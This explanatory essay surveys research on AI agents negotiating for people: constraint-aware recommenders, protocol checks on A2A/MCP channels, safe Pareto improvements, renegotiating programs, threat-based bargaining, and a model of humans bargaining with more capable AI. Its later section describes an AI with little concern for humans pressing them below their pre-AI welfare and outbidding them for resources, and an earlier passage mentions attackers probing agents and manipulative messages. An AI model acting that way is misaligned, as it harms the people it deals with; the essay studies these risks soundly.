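A system that recommends deals to both sides can apply their limits while it generates the recommendation. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a pair of payoffs, one for each party. At each step, a correction raises the payoff of any party still below its limit. Other corrections keep the two payoffs from drifting far apart. These corrections don't require retraining the model. On one synthetic dataset and two collections of human negotiations, at least 99.7% of the recommendations met both parties' limits.

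The test was easy to pass because Singh set the value of walking away to zero for both parties, so almost any recommendation that gives each side something passes. Singh proves that each correction helps a party below its limit, but the corrections together may not be enough to bring that party up to its limit.

The system must also turn the payoffs into a division of goods, and that step can break a limit again. Suppose two campers both value a tent at 0.7 and a lamp at 0.3, and each could get 0.4 elsewhere. The model can recommend 0.5 for each, but whoever gets the lamp ends up with 0.3, below the 0.4 available elsewhere. The right outcome is no deal, but Singh designed the system to always recommend something. Its users would still need to check the final division of goods against each person's limit.

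When the two agents belong to different owners, the check can run on the channel between them. Albayaydh and Zhao propose this for Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's standard for communication between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools. Both standards specify how messages travel, but neither requires the resulting deals to be rational. Their proposed software checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. It returns messages that break a rule and flags suspicious ones, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than their previous one.

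The researchers tested this on two small Llama models that had to divide two goods, with 30 trials per model in each condition. They measured efficiency, the joint value of the deal as a share of the maximum. The check made efficiency more consistent but did not clearly raise it. The standard deviation fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for one model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the other, while average efficiency rose from 0.758 to 0.782 for the first and fell from 0.835 to 0.828 for the second. The check's rules covered turns, shares and deadlines but not either party's own limit, so the experiment doesn't show how many losing deals such software would stop.

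A shared channel could also enforce each party's limit as a rule. But its operator would then hold both limits and know the exact size of the surplus, which is sensitive information to give a marketplace that may favour one side. The bicycle seller can avoid this by running her own check on her agent's outgoing messages, since that check needs only her limit.

### What the check still allows

Even a perfect check guarantees only a gain of zero or more, so it permits a price of 60. Requiring a gain above zero barely helps, because a price of 60.01 would pass. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept an average of just 11.6% of the surplus when it bought from o3, which corresponds to paying about 95 for the bicycle, and the check would have allowed those deals.

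The check also depends on an accurate limit. If the seller's neighbour would pay 70, a sale at 63 passes although it leaves her 7 worse off than selling to him. If the neighbour has lost interest and her next-best offer is 40, the check blocks a sale at 55 that would have gained her 15. She, not her agent, needs to update the limit when her alternatives change, because an agent under pressure may be repeating what the other side told it.

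A buyer who learns the seller's limit can offer 60 and wait. Sellers in Zhu and colleagues' simulations similarly set their prices at budgets that buyers had revealed. Code can search outgoing messages for the number, and TERMS-Bench has an optional flag for such leaks, but a text search would miss a hint like "my neighbour has offered nearly that much". The check itself can leak the limit. If the buyer's agent received an error message whenever it offered less than 60, it could find the limit by trying one price after another, so the check should report blocks only to the seller's side. Albayaydh and Zhao also warn that attackers could use verification tools to probe a counterpart's system for weaknesses. They acknowledge that their software can't detect manipulative wording in a message whose checkable fields are all valid.

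Some deals include terms that the check can't value. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, agents can add extras to an offer, and the prompt encourages them to explore bonuses and bundles, but the formula for each side's gain counts only the price. If a seller's minimum is 60 and her agent agrees to 62 plus a delivery that costs her 5, such a formula shows a gain of 2 when she has lost 3. A protocol could forbid terms that it can't value, or pass those deals to a person. Forbidding them is safer but rules out useful trades, such as a slightly lower price in return for collection the same day.

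Bargaining also takes time, which the check doesn't count. Suppose each round of haggling costs the seller 0.50 and she reaches a price of 61 after six rounds. The deal passes, but she has spent 3 to gain 1 and would have done better to sell to her neighbour at once. Liang and Xu recommend capping the number of rounds and setting procedures for stalled talks and for final offers when a deal is urgent. The models in their experiment took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. After the penalty for delay, the models kept 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% in the benchmark.

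The cap on rounds shouldn't be too tight, because the flagship models took the most rounds and also came closest to the maximum joint surplus before the delay penalty. A protocol with a cap should probably give the final offer to the weaker side, because a buyer who knows he has the final offer can hold out until then and propose exactly 60, which will pass the check.

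## Guaranteeing that nobody does worse than without the protocol

A price of 63 for the bicycle passes every check on the seller's limit but gives her only 3 of the 40 available. In 1985 Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, proposed a method that could improve her position without taking anything from the buyer, which he called a post-settlement settlement. The two sides first negotiate and sign a deal as usual. Each then tells a mediator in confidence what it values, and the mediator looks for a deal that both prefer. If either side rejects the new deal, the signed one stands.

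Suppose the seller also has a child seat that fits the bicycle, worth 2 to her and 8 to the buyer, but neither agent brought it up. The mediator could propose selling the bicycle and seat together for 68. The seller would receive 5 more and give up a seat worth 2 to her, so her gain would rise from 3 to 6. The buyer would pay 5 more for a seat worth 8 to him, so his gain would rise from 37 to 40. Any price from 65 to 71 would leave both at least as well off as the signed deal, and the seller's share of the extra 6 depends on the price the mediator proposes.

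The search for a better deal can also fail. When price is the only issue, no second deal can be better for both sides. If the first talks fail, there is no signed deal to improve. People who know a second round is coming may also bargain differently in the first. The buyer might press harder on price because he expects the mediator to repair any damage. The signed deal would then differ from the one the two sides would have reached without a mediator, so the right to fall back on it would not guarantee that each side does at least as well as it would have without the protocol.

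### Comparing two games without predicting either

Safe Pareto improvements address this problem by raising the payoffs of a bargaining game while keeping the players' incentives the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with an example in which two countries want the same desert, which has oil under it. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so arming is always the better choice and both arm. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each gets 1.

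Each government leaves the decision to a representative it trusts. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both governments tell their representatives to leave the army at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war, with a payoff of −3. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so they should demand or refrain just as they would have with armies. But a clash now means two unarmed leaders meeting in the desert, which is actually worth 1 to each country. Every other outcome keeps its old value. Whatever the representatives choose, both countries do at least as well as before, and war is no longer possible.

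The argument rests on two assumptions:

- Players never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does. Removing such actions doesn't change how they play the rest of the game.
- Players play two games in the same way if the games have the same strategic structure. Two games have the same structure if their actions match up one to one and the match turns each player's payoff *v* in the first game into *mv* + *b* in the second. The numbers *m* and *b* may differ between players, but *m* must be positive. Game theorists call such games isomorphic.

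Rescaling payoffs this way never changes which action is best against a given opponent, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which day was hottest.

Every player does at least as well in a replacement game, however the original would have gone, if two conditions hold. First, the two games match once dominated actions are removed from both, with each payoff *v* in the original corresponding to *mv* + *b* in the replacement. Second, *mv* + *b* is at least as large as *v* for every payoff that is still possible. The players don't have to forecast the original game or agree on a forecast, so two players who are each sure they would have won can both accept the replacement, although they could never agree on a fixed compromise. A no-protocol floor, by contrast, protects each side only on average.

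### Chicken with Concede

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare or swerve. Haggling is similar, since there is no sale if both sides hold out for their own prices. In the paper's version of Chicken, Player 2 has a third action, Concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing, whatever Player 1 does. Swerving always gives Player 2 at least 1, so Concede is strictly dominated and Player 2 should never use it.

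Concede is still useful to the pair, because its payoffs add up to 8 and those of every other outcome add up to 6 or less. The players can agree in advance to use it and share the proceeds. They replace the original game with a token game, in which each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and both reveal their papers at the same time. The papers matter only because both players have committed to act, and to pay each other, according to what they wrote. The agreement turns every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5.

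| Papers (Player 1, Player 2) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A random draw makes both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

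The agreement has to keep a penalty for a clash. If it gave both players 4 whenever both dared, daring would be the better choice against either action. Both would then dare and get 4, so a player who would have won 5 in the original game would be worse off. A clash payoff of −2 is as bad relative to the other new payoffs as −9 was relative to the old ones. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, for example, each dares one time in six in both games, and a player's expected payoff rises from 2.67 in the original game to 3.83 in the new one.

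### Who gets the improvement

Suppose Player 2 is the weaker party and would have swerved against a daring opponent. The token game raises Player 2's payoff from 1 to 3 and leaves Player 1's at 5, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2. Player 1 still prevails for the same reasons as before, because a positive *m* keeps each player's outcomes in the same order. The token game therefore raises the weaker party's minimum outcome without removing whatever was unfair about the contest.

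DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give a starker example, in which two parties would go to war over some territory but agree to hold a lottery with the same odds instead. The weaker side avoids the destruction, but if it had a one in ten chance of winning the war, it still loses the territory nine times in ten. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, considers it an advantage that such schemes don't change bargaining power, because higher demands could make conflict more likely and lower ones could make a party easier to exploit. The group also sees an advantage in the parties not having to agree on what is fair. A weaker party may have to accept unchanged bargaining power to get the stronger one to join voluntarily.

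The weaker party may get none of the improvement. In Chicken with Concede, the players could instead add 2 to every payoff of Player 1 and leave Player 2's payoffs unchanged. The outcome (5, 1) would become (7, 1), and (1, 5) would become (3, 5). The totals never exceed 8, so the same kinds of commitments and payments can produce these outcomes. This is also a safe Pareto improvement, and a Player 1 who expects to prevail would prefer it. Choosing among safe improvements is therefore itself a bargaining problem, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem.

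Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how much depends on that choice. They generated random games and looked at those in which both players could gain from a token game with payments but preferred different versions. Under one player's favourite version, the other received on average 8.6% of the most it could have gained. The Nash solution would have given each player about 62% of its maximum gain. A protocol that lets the stronger party pick the version may therefore give the weaker one little beyond the guarantee that it won't end up worse off.

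A regulator could impose changes that the parties would not agree to on their own. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the theory to an outsider who chooses which game others play and may care about only one of them. For instance, moving one unit of payoff from Player 1 to Player 2 in every outcome keeps the strategic structure and is certain to help Player 2. But Player 1 always loses the same amount, so the regulator would have to compel Player 1 to take part.

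### Promises that someone can check

In the desert story, each government has to be sure that the other's representative really treats an unarmed clash as a war, but it is hard to know someone else's goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study commitments that an observer can verify afterwards from the players' actions. Someone who has seen the two papers, the random draw and the payments knows whether both sides kept their word. A court could then enforce the agreement, or the players could keep it to protect their reputations.

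In Chicken with Concede, the weaker side can end up worse off than without the protocol if enforcement fails. Player 2 has to concede before receiving 3. If Player 1 then refuses to pay, Player 2 gets 0, which is less than the 1 from swerving in the original game. Player 1 could remove this risk by placing 5 in escrow beforehand, since no outcome requires a larger payment.

The penalty for a clash is harder to enforce. When the random draw assigns daring to both players, both would rather ignore it, and if they expect to ignore it, daring becomes safer and the two games no longer match. The players could instead both swerve, for 3 each, and forfeit deposits of 5 each, leaving each with −2, the same as a clash. Someone outside the game would have to hold the deposits and refuse to return them even if both players asked.

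One side can sometimes make both sides better off even if only it can make a binding commitment. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two robots that share a resource. Player 1's robot has an incentive to steal it, so Player 2's robot guards it, which slows both down. The robots also do better if they work on the same project, but their owners prefer different ones. If they end up on the same project, the payoffs are 2 for Player 1 and 4 for Player 2, or the reverse. Player 1 can raise both players' payoffs without any commitment from Player 2 by binding its own robot to use the resource honestly and rewarding it as if the old payoffs applied. Player 2's robot then no longer needs to stand guard, and the payoffs become (3, 5) and (5, 3).

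A party with that power can also use it to harm the other side. Player 1 could bind its robot to Player 1's favourite project, which would give Player 1 a payoff of 5 and Player 2 only 3, when Player 2 might otherwise have had 4. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that people often resist such tactics out of fairness or to build a reputation for resisting coercion. Such resistance gives little protection to a consumer who deals with a large company only once.

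The weaker side may also be unable to tell whether the two games match. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* considers agreements to give up certain actions and proves that checking whether such an agreement is a safe improvement is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same shape. Finding a safe improvement is NP-complete, so computer scientists believe there is no fast general way to do it. But these results concern large games in which the checker has to find the match unaided. A protocol can require whoever proposes the new game to supply the matching of actions and each player's *m* and *b*. The other side then only has to confirm which actions are dominated and do one multiplication and one addition per payoff.

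Even that simple check can be worth doing. The main example in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* is a dispute over a sea passage, in which each payoff *v* is supposed to become 0.6*v* + 2. If both countries send their navies, each gets −10, so the new payoff should be −4, but the paper gives −5.5. With −5.5, in the equilibrium where both sides randomise, each would send its navy about 19% of the time, instead of 23% as in the original game. With −4, the new game gives 23% too.

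The arithmetic also depends on everyone knowing the payoffs. In a sale, each side knows only its own limit and has reasons to misstate it. A buyer who understates what the bicycle is worth to him could propose a game that he falsely presents as matching, and the seller could not detect this by calculation.

### When a safe improvement exists

The existence conditions follow from the straight line *mv* + *b*. Suppose the players can pay each other and might reach an outcome that already has the highest total payoff in the game. Nobody can gain there unless someone else loses, so the new game must leave everyone's payoff in that outcome unchanged. If a player has two different payoffs in such outcomes, the line must leave both unchanged, so it must leave every payoff unchanged. The same is true if the player has only one such payoff but has both higher and lower payoffs elsewhere, because tilting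 the line around that point would reduce payoffs on one side of it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a token game with payments can produce a safe improvement in two cases. In the first, no outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions has the highest total payoff. This happens in Chicken with Concede, where the surviving outcomes total at most 6 and Concede offers a total of 8. In the second, some player gets the same payoff in every surviving outcome with the highest total, that payoff is the player's best or worst, and the player has at least one other payoff.

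The second case can favour whoever is already ahead. In a version of Chicken without Concede, Player 1 gets 6 for prevailing and Player 2 gets 5. The best safe improvement raises Player 1's payoffs from −9, 1 and 3 to −6, 2 and 3.6 but leaves Player 2's unchanged.

Players who can't pay each other may be able to destroy some of their own gains instead, which economists call burning money. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, an outcome worth 4 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2 has to become one worth 5 and 0, but no combination of actions gives Player 1 5 without also giving Player 2 something. So the players choose an outcome worth 5 to each, and Player 2 burns all 5. If Player 2 kept the money, the new game would no longer match the old one. In two-player games where commitments to actions alone can't produce an improvement, adding money burning can benefit only one side.

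To see how often each method works, the researchers generated 350,000 two-player games with three to nine actions per player and payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe improvement | Games where only one side can gain |
|---|---|---|
| A single fixed outcome | 7.5% | 0% |
| New goals for their representatives | 6.4% | 0% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
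| A token game with money burning | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |

Payments make a large difference, but mostly by adding improvements that help one player and leave the other where it was. Both players could gain in only about 13% of the games. Real bargaining may also offer less room for improvement than games with random payoffs, because the parties' interests are often more directly opposed.

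The bicycle sale shows how limiting these conditions can be. In its simplest form, each side either holds firm or gives way. The price is 85 if only the seller holds firm, 63 if only the buyer does and 74 if neither does. If both hold firm, there is no sale. Every sale produces the full surplus of 40, but each side's gain is different at each of the three prices. The conditions therefore fail, and the two parties can't safely improve a pure price haggle through promises and payments to each other, even if half of all such haggles collapse.

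### Selling the risk of a breakdown

The players may still be able to do this with an outsider's money. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme, they sell an outside bettor a claim that pays out when they would have reached a bad outcome. In the bicycle example, the claim would pay 40 if both sides held firm. A bettor who thought this had a 50% chance of happening would value the claim at 20. The bicycle's seller and buyer would split the 20 equally and then play the token game.

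If either side gave way, the sale would go through at the usual price. If both held firm, it would still go through, but the buyer would pay 60 to the seller and 40 to the bettor, so neither side would gain from the sale itself. Each side would keep the 10 from the bettor in every case. A seller who would have gained 3 would instead gain 13, and one whose talks would have failed would gain 10 instead of nothing. Together, the two sides would recover the 20 that failed talks cost them on average.

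Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove this more generally. If the bettor pays the full expected value of the claim, the players' expected total payoff rises to the highest the game allows. This expectation is based on the bettor's estimate of how the players will act. Some improvement is possible in almost any game where the total payoff varies between outcomes.

The scheme needs safeguards, because selling the claim must not affect how the game is played. The players must not commit to a strategy before the sale, because they could then raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also shouldn't learn the price until they have played, since they might infer something about each other from it. Someone therefore has to hold the money in escrow until then. The bettor must have no influence over the game. A marketplace that runs the negotiations would be a poor choice of bettor, because it would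 profit whenever the negotiations broke down.

Few people would bet on one bicycle sale, but two pairs of traders could swap claims so that each pair receives the other's payout. The swap doesn't require anyone to estimate probabilities. Both versions require the parties to know the size of the surplus and to be able to afford the payments. A weaker party with little cash might be unable to cover its part of a large payout.

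### Programs that renegotiate

Some AI agents may be able to make commitments that depend on each other's code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use this to automate something close to Raiffa's second round. Each side submits a renegotiation program, which contains a default bargaining strategy and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It works as follows:

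1. The program reads the other side's program. If that isn't a renegotiation program, it plays its default strategy.
2. If both are renegotiation programs, it works out what the two default strategies would do against each other.
3. If both rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, the programs carry out the improvement.
4. If the rules disagree, the programs carry out the default outcome.

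Unlike Raiffa's procedure, this also covers talks that would have failed. In the researchers' example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. If both assistants use renegotiation programs that replace a clash with slot 3, each principal gets 1.

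DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a party never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to its default strategy, provided it is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. The two sides still have to propose the same improvement, so a more elaborate version lets each side announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program. Under similar assumptions, parties have no reason to refuse a version that guarantees each at least the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome.

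The value of that guarantee depends on the game. In the scheduling example it is 1, which is better than no meeting. In the bicycle sale, the seller's worst Pareto-optimal price within the two limits is 60, where she gains nothing, so the guarantee is no better than the no-deal floor. The guarantee helps a weaker party only when giving in completely would still be better for them than no deal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, has since identified a flaw in the more elaborate program. The program offers its fallback outcome to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, so the counterpart has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but the group has not yet formally confirmed this. The results also assume that each side can read the other's code exactly and knows all the payoffs. Companies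 whose agents compete may be unwilling to reveal that much, and reading a language model's code would not show how it will bargain.

### When protection changes the bargaining

Even a sound scheme can change what the parties do before it begins. People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that bargainers may likewise start with higher demands if they expect a breakdown to do less harm. Their counterparts would foresee this and might refuse to take part.

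The group discusses two conditions that could prevent it. Under participation independence, a party makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. Foreknowledge independence is stricter in one respect, because the demands must also match what the party would have asked for if it had known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. A party that demands 60% of the surplus from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known its counterpart would stay out, meets the first condition and fails the second. Researchers haven't settled which is necessary. Both are hard to enforce, since an outsider can't easily observe what someone would have demanded in other circumstances.

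The assumptions about how people play are also least reliable for weak agents. Weaker language models sometimes accept deals that their instructions rule out, which is like choosing Concede in the original game. Suppose Player 1 always dares, and Player 2's agent swerves four times in five but concedes by mistake the rest of the time. Player 1 then expects 5.6 from the original game and only 5 from the token game, so it has a reason to refuse the token game, even though Player 2 would go from 0.8 to 3. A stronger party may therefore stay out of the protocol because it benefits from mistakes that the protocol would prevent.

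Agents also might not play matching games in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can steer players toward one outcome. Language models, for example, often open with round numbers, and rescaling the payoffs could change which numbers look round. Before relying on the guarantee, a marketplace could test this by having the same agents play both versions of a game many times and comparing the results.

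Finally, all these schemes take the original game as given. A party can lower the baseline by making a breakdown more painful for the other side before the protocol starts. A safe Pareto improvement then protects the weaker side only from doing worse than this lowered baseline.

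## How threats lower what the weaker side is guaranteed

The bicycle seller's limit is 60 because her neighbour has offered that much. Suppose the buyer can persuade the neighbour to withdraw the offer, and her next-best offer is 40. If she believes the buyer will do this unless she sells to him, her limit falls to 40. A sale at 45 would then pass a check against her limit, although it leaves her 15 worse off than if the buyer had never contacted her.

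Nash's 1950 bargaining solution took the disagreement point as fixed. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to cases where threats determine that point. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats together set the disagreement point. The parties then share the gains over that point as in the earlier solution. A stronger party can therefore improve its deal before anyone makes an offer, by committing to a threat that would make failure worse for the other side.

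When the two sides can pay each other, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what agreement adds. The first side therefore gets (*T* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, where *T* is the highest total they can reach together and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their disagreement payoffs. A threat gains the side making it half of the harm it would do to the other side, minus half of the harm it would do to itself by carrying it out. The bicycle is worth 100 to the buyer, so *T* is 100. The threat lowers the seller's disagreement payoff from 60 to 40, and the price falls from 80 to 70. If the buyer would have to pay the neighbour 5 to withdraw, the price falls only to 72.50. If he would have to pay 20 or more, the threat gains him nothing.

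Those prices are for equally skilled bargainers. A buyer skilled enough to leave the seller only 7.5% of the surplus would pay 44.50 instead of 63.

A threat works only if the seller believes it, but the buyer gains nothing from carrying it out once the talks have failed. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote a distinction that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten drew in 1972. With fixed threats, the situation determines what happens if there is no deal, while with variable threats the parties choose how they would retaliate and commit to doing it. A single private buyer may find it hard to commit, but a company that deals with thousands of sellers can carry out a few threats to make the rest believable.

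### The same threat against three baselines

A threat also lowers a floor set at the no-protocol baseline. In the earlier example, unassisted talks failed half the time and otherwise closed at 70, so the seller could expect 65. If a threat lowers her limit to 40 and successful talks now close at 50, she can expect only 45, while the no-interaction baseline stays at 60. Safe Pareto improvements have the same weakness as the no-protocol floor.

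| Baseline | Seller's lowest price | Who can manipulate it | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 40 | Anyone who can make failure worse for the other side | What happened after similar talks failed |
| No protocol | 45 | The same people, and anyone who bargains harder while being measured | Similar talks held without the protocol |
| No interaction | 60 | A party that overstates what it had, or whoever picks the starting date | Records from before the first contact |

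The choice of floor matters most when the stronger side has nothing to sell. Suppose someone demands 10 from the seller for not damaging her bicycle, and the damage would cost her 20. A disagreement floor allows the payment because she loses less by paying than by refusing, but a no-interaction floor forbids it because any payment leaves her worse off than if she had never met him.

Estimating the disagreement point is difficult because when talks succeed, nobody observes what would have happened if they had failed. A commenter on Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests using what happened after talks that did break down. This would exclude bluffs, since nobody carries them out. But failed talks may differ from successful ones, and a large company could absorb the losses from carrying out some threats just to lower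 the average.

A marketplace could estimate the no-protocol baseline by leaving a random sample of negotiations outside the protocol. A stronger party that knew about the sample might bargain especially hard in those negotiations to lower the baseline for everyone else. Records from before the protocol was announced avoid this problem, but they go out of date as agents improve.

The neighbour's written offer would be good evidence of the no-interaction baseline if it predates the buyer's first message, though the seller could still invent an offer of 75. A large buyer could also change conditions before the chosen date, for instance by driving rival buyers out of business before approaching any sellers. The longer a relationship lasts, the harder it is to say what the weaker side would have had without it, because someone who has sold through one platform for ten years, for example, has no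 recent record of selling without it.

### Humans as the weaker party

Some economists and AI executives hope that people and AI will need each other, so the relationship will stay good for both. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) objects that a relationship is good for both only if each side does better than it would without the other. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if they reach no deal, and this can be less than it would have without the other side.

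The model has one unit of resources to divide:

- Humans get a share *x* and a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and *s* is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. AI raises *s*.
- The AI produces κ(1 − *x*) towards its own goal, where κ is its capability, as long as humans get the minimum share *k* that sustains their labour and institutions. Below that share it produces only a fraction θ of this amount. A θ of 0 means that it depends on humans completely, and a θ of 1 means that it doesn't need them.
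- The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its output plus α times the human payoff, so α measures its alignment with humans.
- If bargaining fails, humans get (1 − δ) times their pre-AI payoff. The AI gets what it would with all the resources and no human contribution.

Suppose *s* is 4. Humans then need a share of 1/*s*, or 0.25, to match their pre-AI payoff of 0.63. If δ is 0.5, failed bargaining would leave them with a payoff of 0.32, the same as they would get from a share of about 0.095. They would therefore accept any share above 0.095, even though any share below 0.25 leaves them worse off than before AI. A share of 0.15, for example, gives them a payoff of 0.45, which is 29% below the pre-AI level.

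An AI with no concern for humans (α = 0) will give them a share only in return for what they contribute. It gets κθ alone and κ(1 − *x*) with human help, so it gains from a deal only when *x* is below 1 − θ. If *h* is the share humans need to match their pre-AI payoff, a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only when θ < 1 − max(*h*, *k*). Capability (κ) multiplies both of the AI's options equally, so it drops out of the condition. With *h* at 0.25 and *k* at 0.05, θ must be below 0.75. At a θ of 0.8, both sides would accept any share from about 0.095 to 0.2, all of which leave humans below 0.63.

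Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee humans a deal that improves on the pre-AI world. At a θ of 0.6, the AI could give humans a share of up to 0.4 and still gain. With equal bargaining power and a δ of 0.5, however, the Nash solution gives humans a share of only about 0.23 and a payoff of 0.60, which doesn't improve on the pre-AI world. If humans lost nothing when bargaining failed, the same rule would give them a share of 0.32 and a payoff of 0.72, which does. The prospect of loss makes this difference even though nobody carries out a threat. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, the human payoff in this example falls to 0.32, even if the AI depends on humans completely.

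Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. The condition held in 62.3% of them, but an AI with no concern for humans reached a deal that benefited both sides in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges of settings Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts.

### What alignment has to supply

Humans have a second source of leverage if they can impose costs on the AI when bargaining fails. Once the AI no longer needs them, this threat preserves their pre-AI payoff only if they could destroy more than a share *h* of what the AI could produce (25% in the example). Being able to destroy 30 units would be enough against an AI that could produce 100, but not against one that could produce 1,000. Even when the threat works, Mohseni doesn't count the relationship as mutually beneficial, because the AI would do better without humans.

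Without leverage, humans depend on the AI's concern for them. Giving them the share *h* reduces the AI's own output by κ*h* and gives them a payoff of 0.63, so alignment must be at least κ*h*/(κ*h* + 0.63). With *h* at 0.25, the minimum is about 0.80 when κ is 10, 0.975 when it is 100 and 0.997 when it is 1,000. These figures depend on the units for the two payoffs, but in any fixed units the required alignment approaches perfect alignment as capability grows.

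That alignment also has to last. If AI systems that keep more resources spread faster, one that leaves humans a quarter of its resources will spread more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. To prevent this, sanctions must take at least a quarter of the selfish system's resources on average, for instance through a 50% chance of taking half.

The result about near-perfect alignment depends on a premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to its value to humans. In the simulations, 42% of the combinations of settings required an alignment of 0.9 or more with this premise, and none did without it. Mohseni also assumes, without deriving it from the model, that more capable AI will depend less on humans, bargain better, lose less from conflict and make humans lose more from it.

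One objection is that humans would keep their leverage because comparative advantage may keep their work useful. Mohseni replies that useful work only puts θ below 1. The work must also be worth more than the share humans need, and they can collect its value only if the AI can't get the same help elsewhere. If several groups offered the same help, they would undercut one another until each got only its disagreement payoff. Competition among AIs for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ.

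An AI that needs nothing from humans might leave them alone, and Mohseni accepts that δ would then be zero and humans would keep what they had. But δ can be positive without war or deliberate threats, because an AI that outbids people for land and energy also reduces what they have without an agreement. Economic growth could mean that supporting humans takes only a small share of an AI's resources, and Mohseni agrees that this may reduce the alignment required. An AI with no concern for humans would still have no reason to give up even that small share. Laws could set a minimum, but someone would have to enforce them after humans had lost their leverage, so the outcome would depend on the enforcer's concern for people.

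### Putting a price on threats

An arbitrator who knows what each side can do to the other could take those threats into account without letting anyone carry them out. Kalai and Kalai's coco (cooperative-competitive) value does this by splitting a game in two. If an outcome pays the players *a* and *b*, each gets the average, (*a* + *b*)/2, in the cooperative game. In the competitive game, the first gets (*a* − *b*)/2 and the second gets (*b* − *a*)/2. Each player's coco value is the highest average in the cooperative game plus what that player can guarantee in the competitive game. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), a shorter account of the theory, notes that both parts are easy to compute.

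In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. If they choose the same place, they split its customers. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. They earn the most together if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach, for a total of $240 or an average of $120. In the competitive game both choose the beach, where they would earn $50 and $100. Their average there is $75, so the first is $25 below it and the second is $25 above it. The coco value applies the same $25 difference to the $120 average, which gives the first $95 and the second $145. To reach this split, the second earns $200 at the beach and pays $55 of it to the first.

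The coco value always reaches the highest possible total and gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself alone. It is also the only rule that meets six conditions, one of which is that a player can't gain by losing options. It requires two players who can pay each other and make binding agreements. If they have private information, the arbitrator must also be able to observe the relevant payoffs afterwards. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) have developed a value for more than two players that matches the coco value for two.

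The coco value gives a player more when it can threaten to hurt the other side more than itself. Suppose two players get 2 each if they cooperate, but the first can instead cut the second's payoff to 0 without reducing its own. The coco value is then 3 for the first player and 1 for the second, so the second pays 1 to avoid the harm. If carrying out the threat would lower the first player's payoff by more than the second's, both keep 2. Kalai and Kalai present this as an advantage over a rival rule that rewards both threats equally. The coco value protects a weaker party from threats that would hurt the stronger party more, but it offers much less protection from a company that can close a customer's account and lose almost nothing.

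Diffractor points out that the rule therefore encourages people to invent new ways of hurting each other. If one side can inflict a harm at no loss to itself, and the victim would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the ability to inflict that harm is worth $500 in negotiations. Diffractor would drop the condition that having extra options never hurts a player. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver whose car came without a steering wheel can expect others to swerve. If that driver could swerve too, the others would have less reason to give way.

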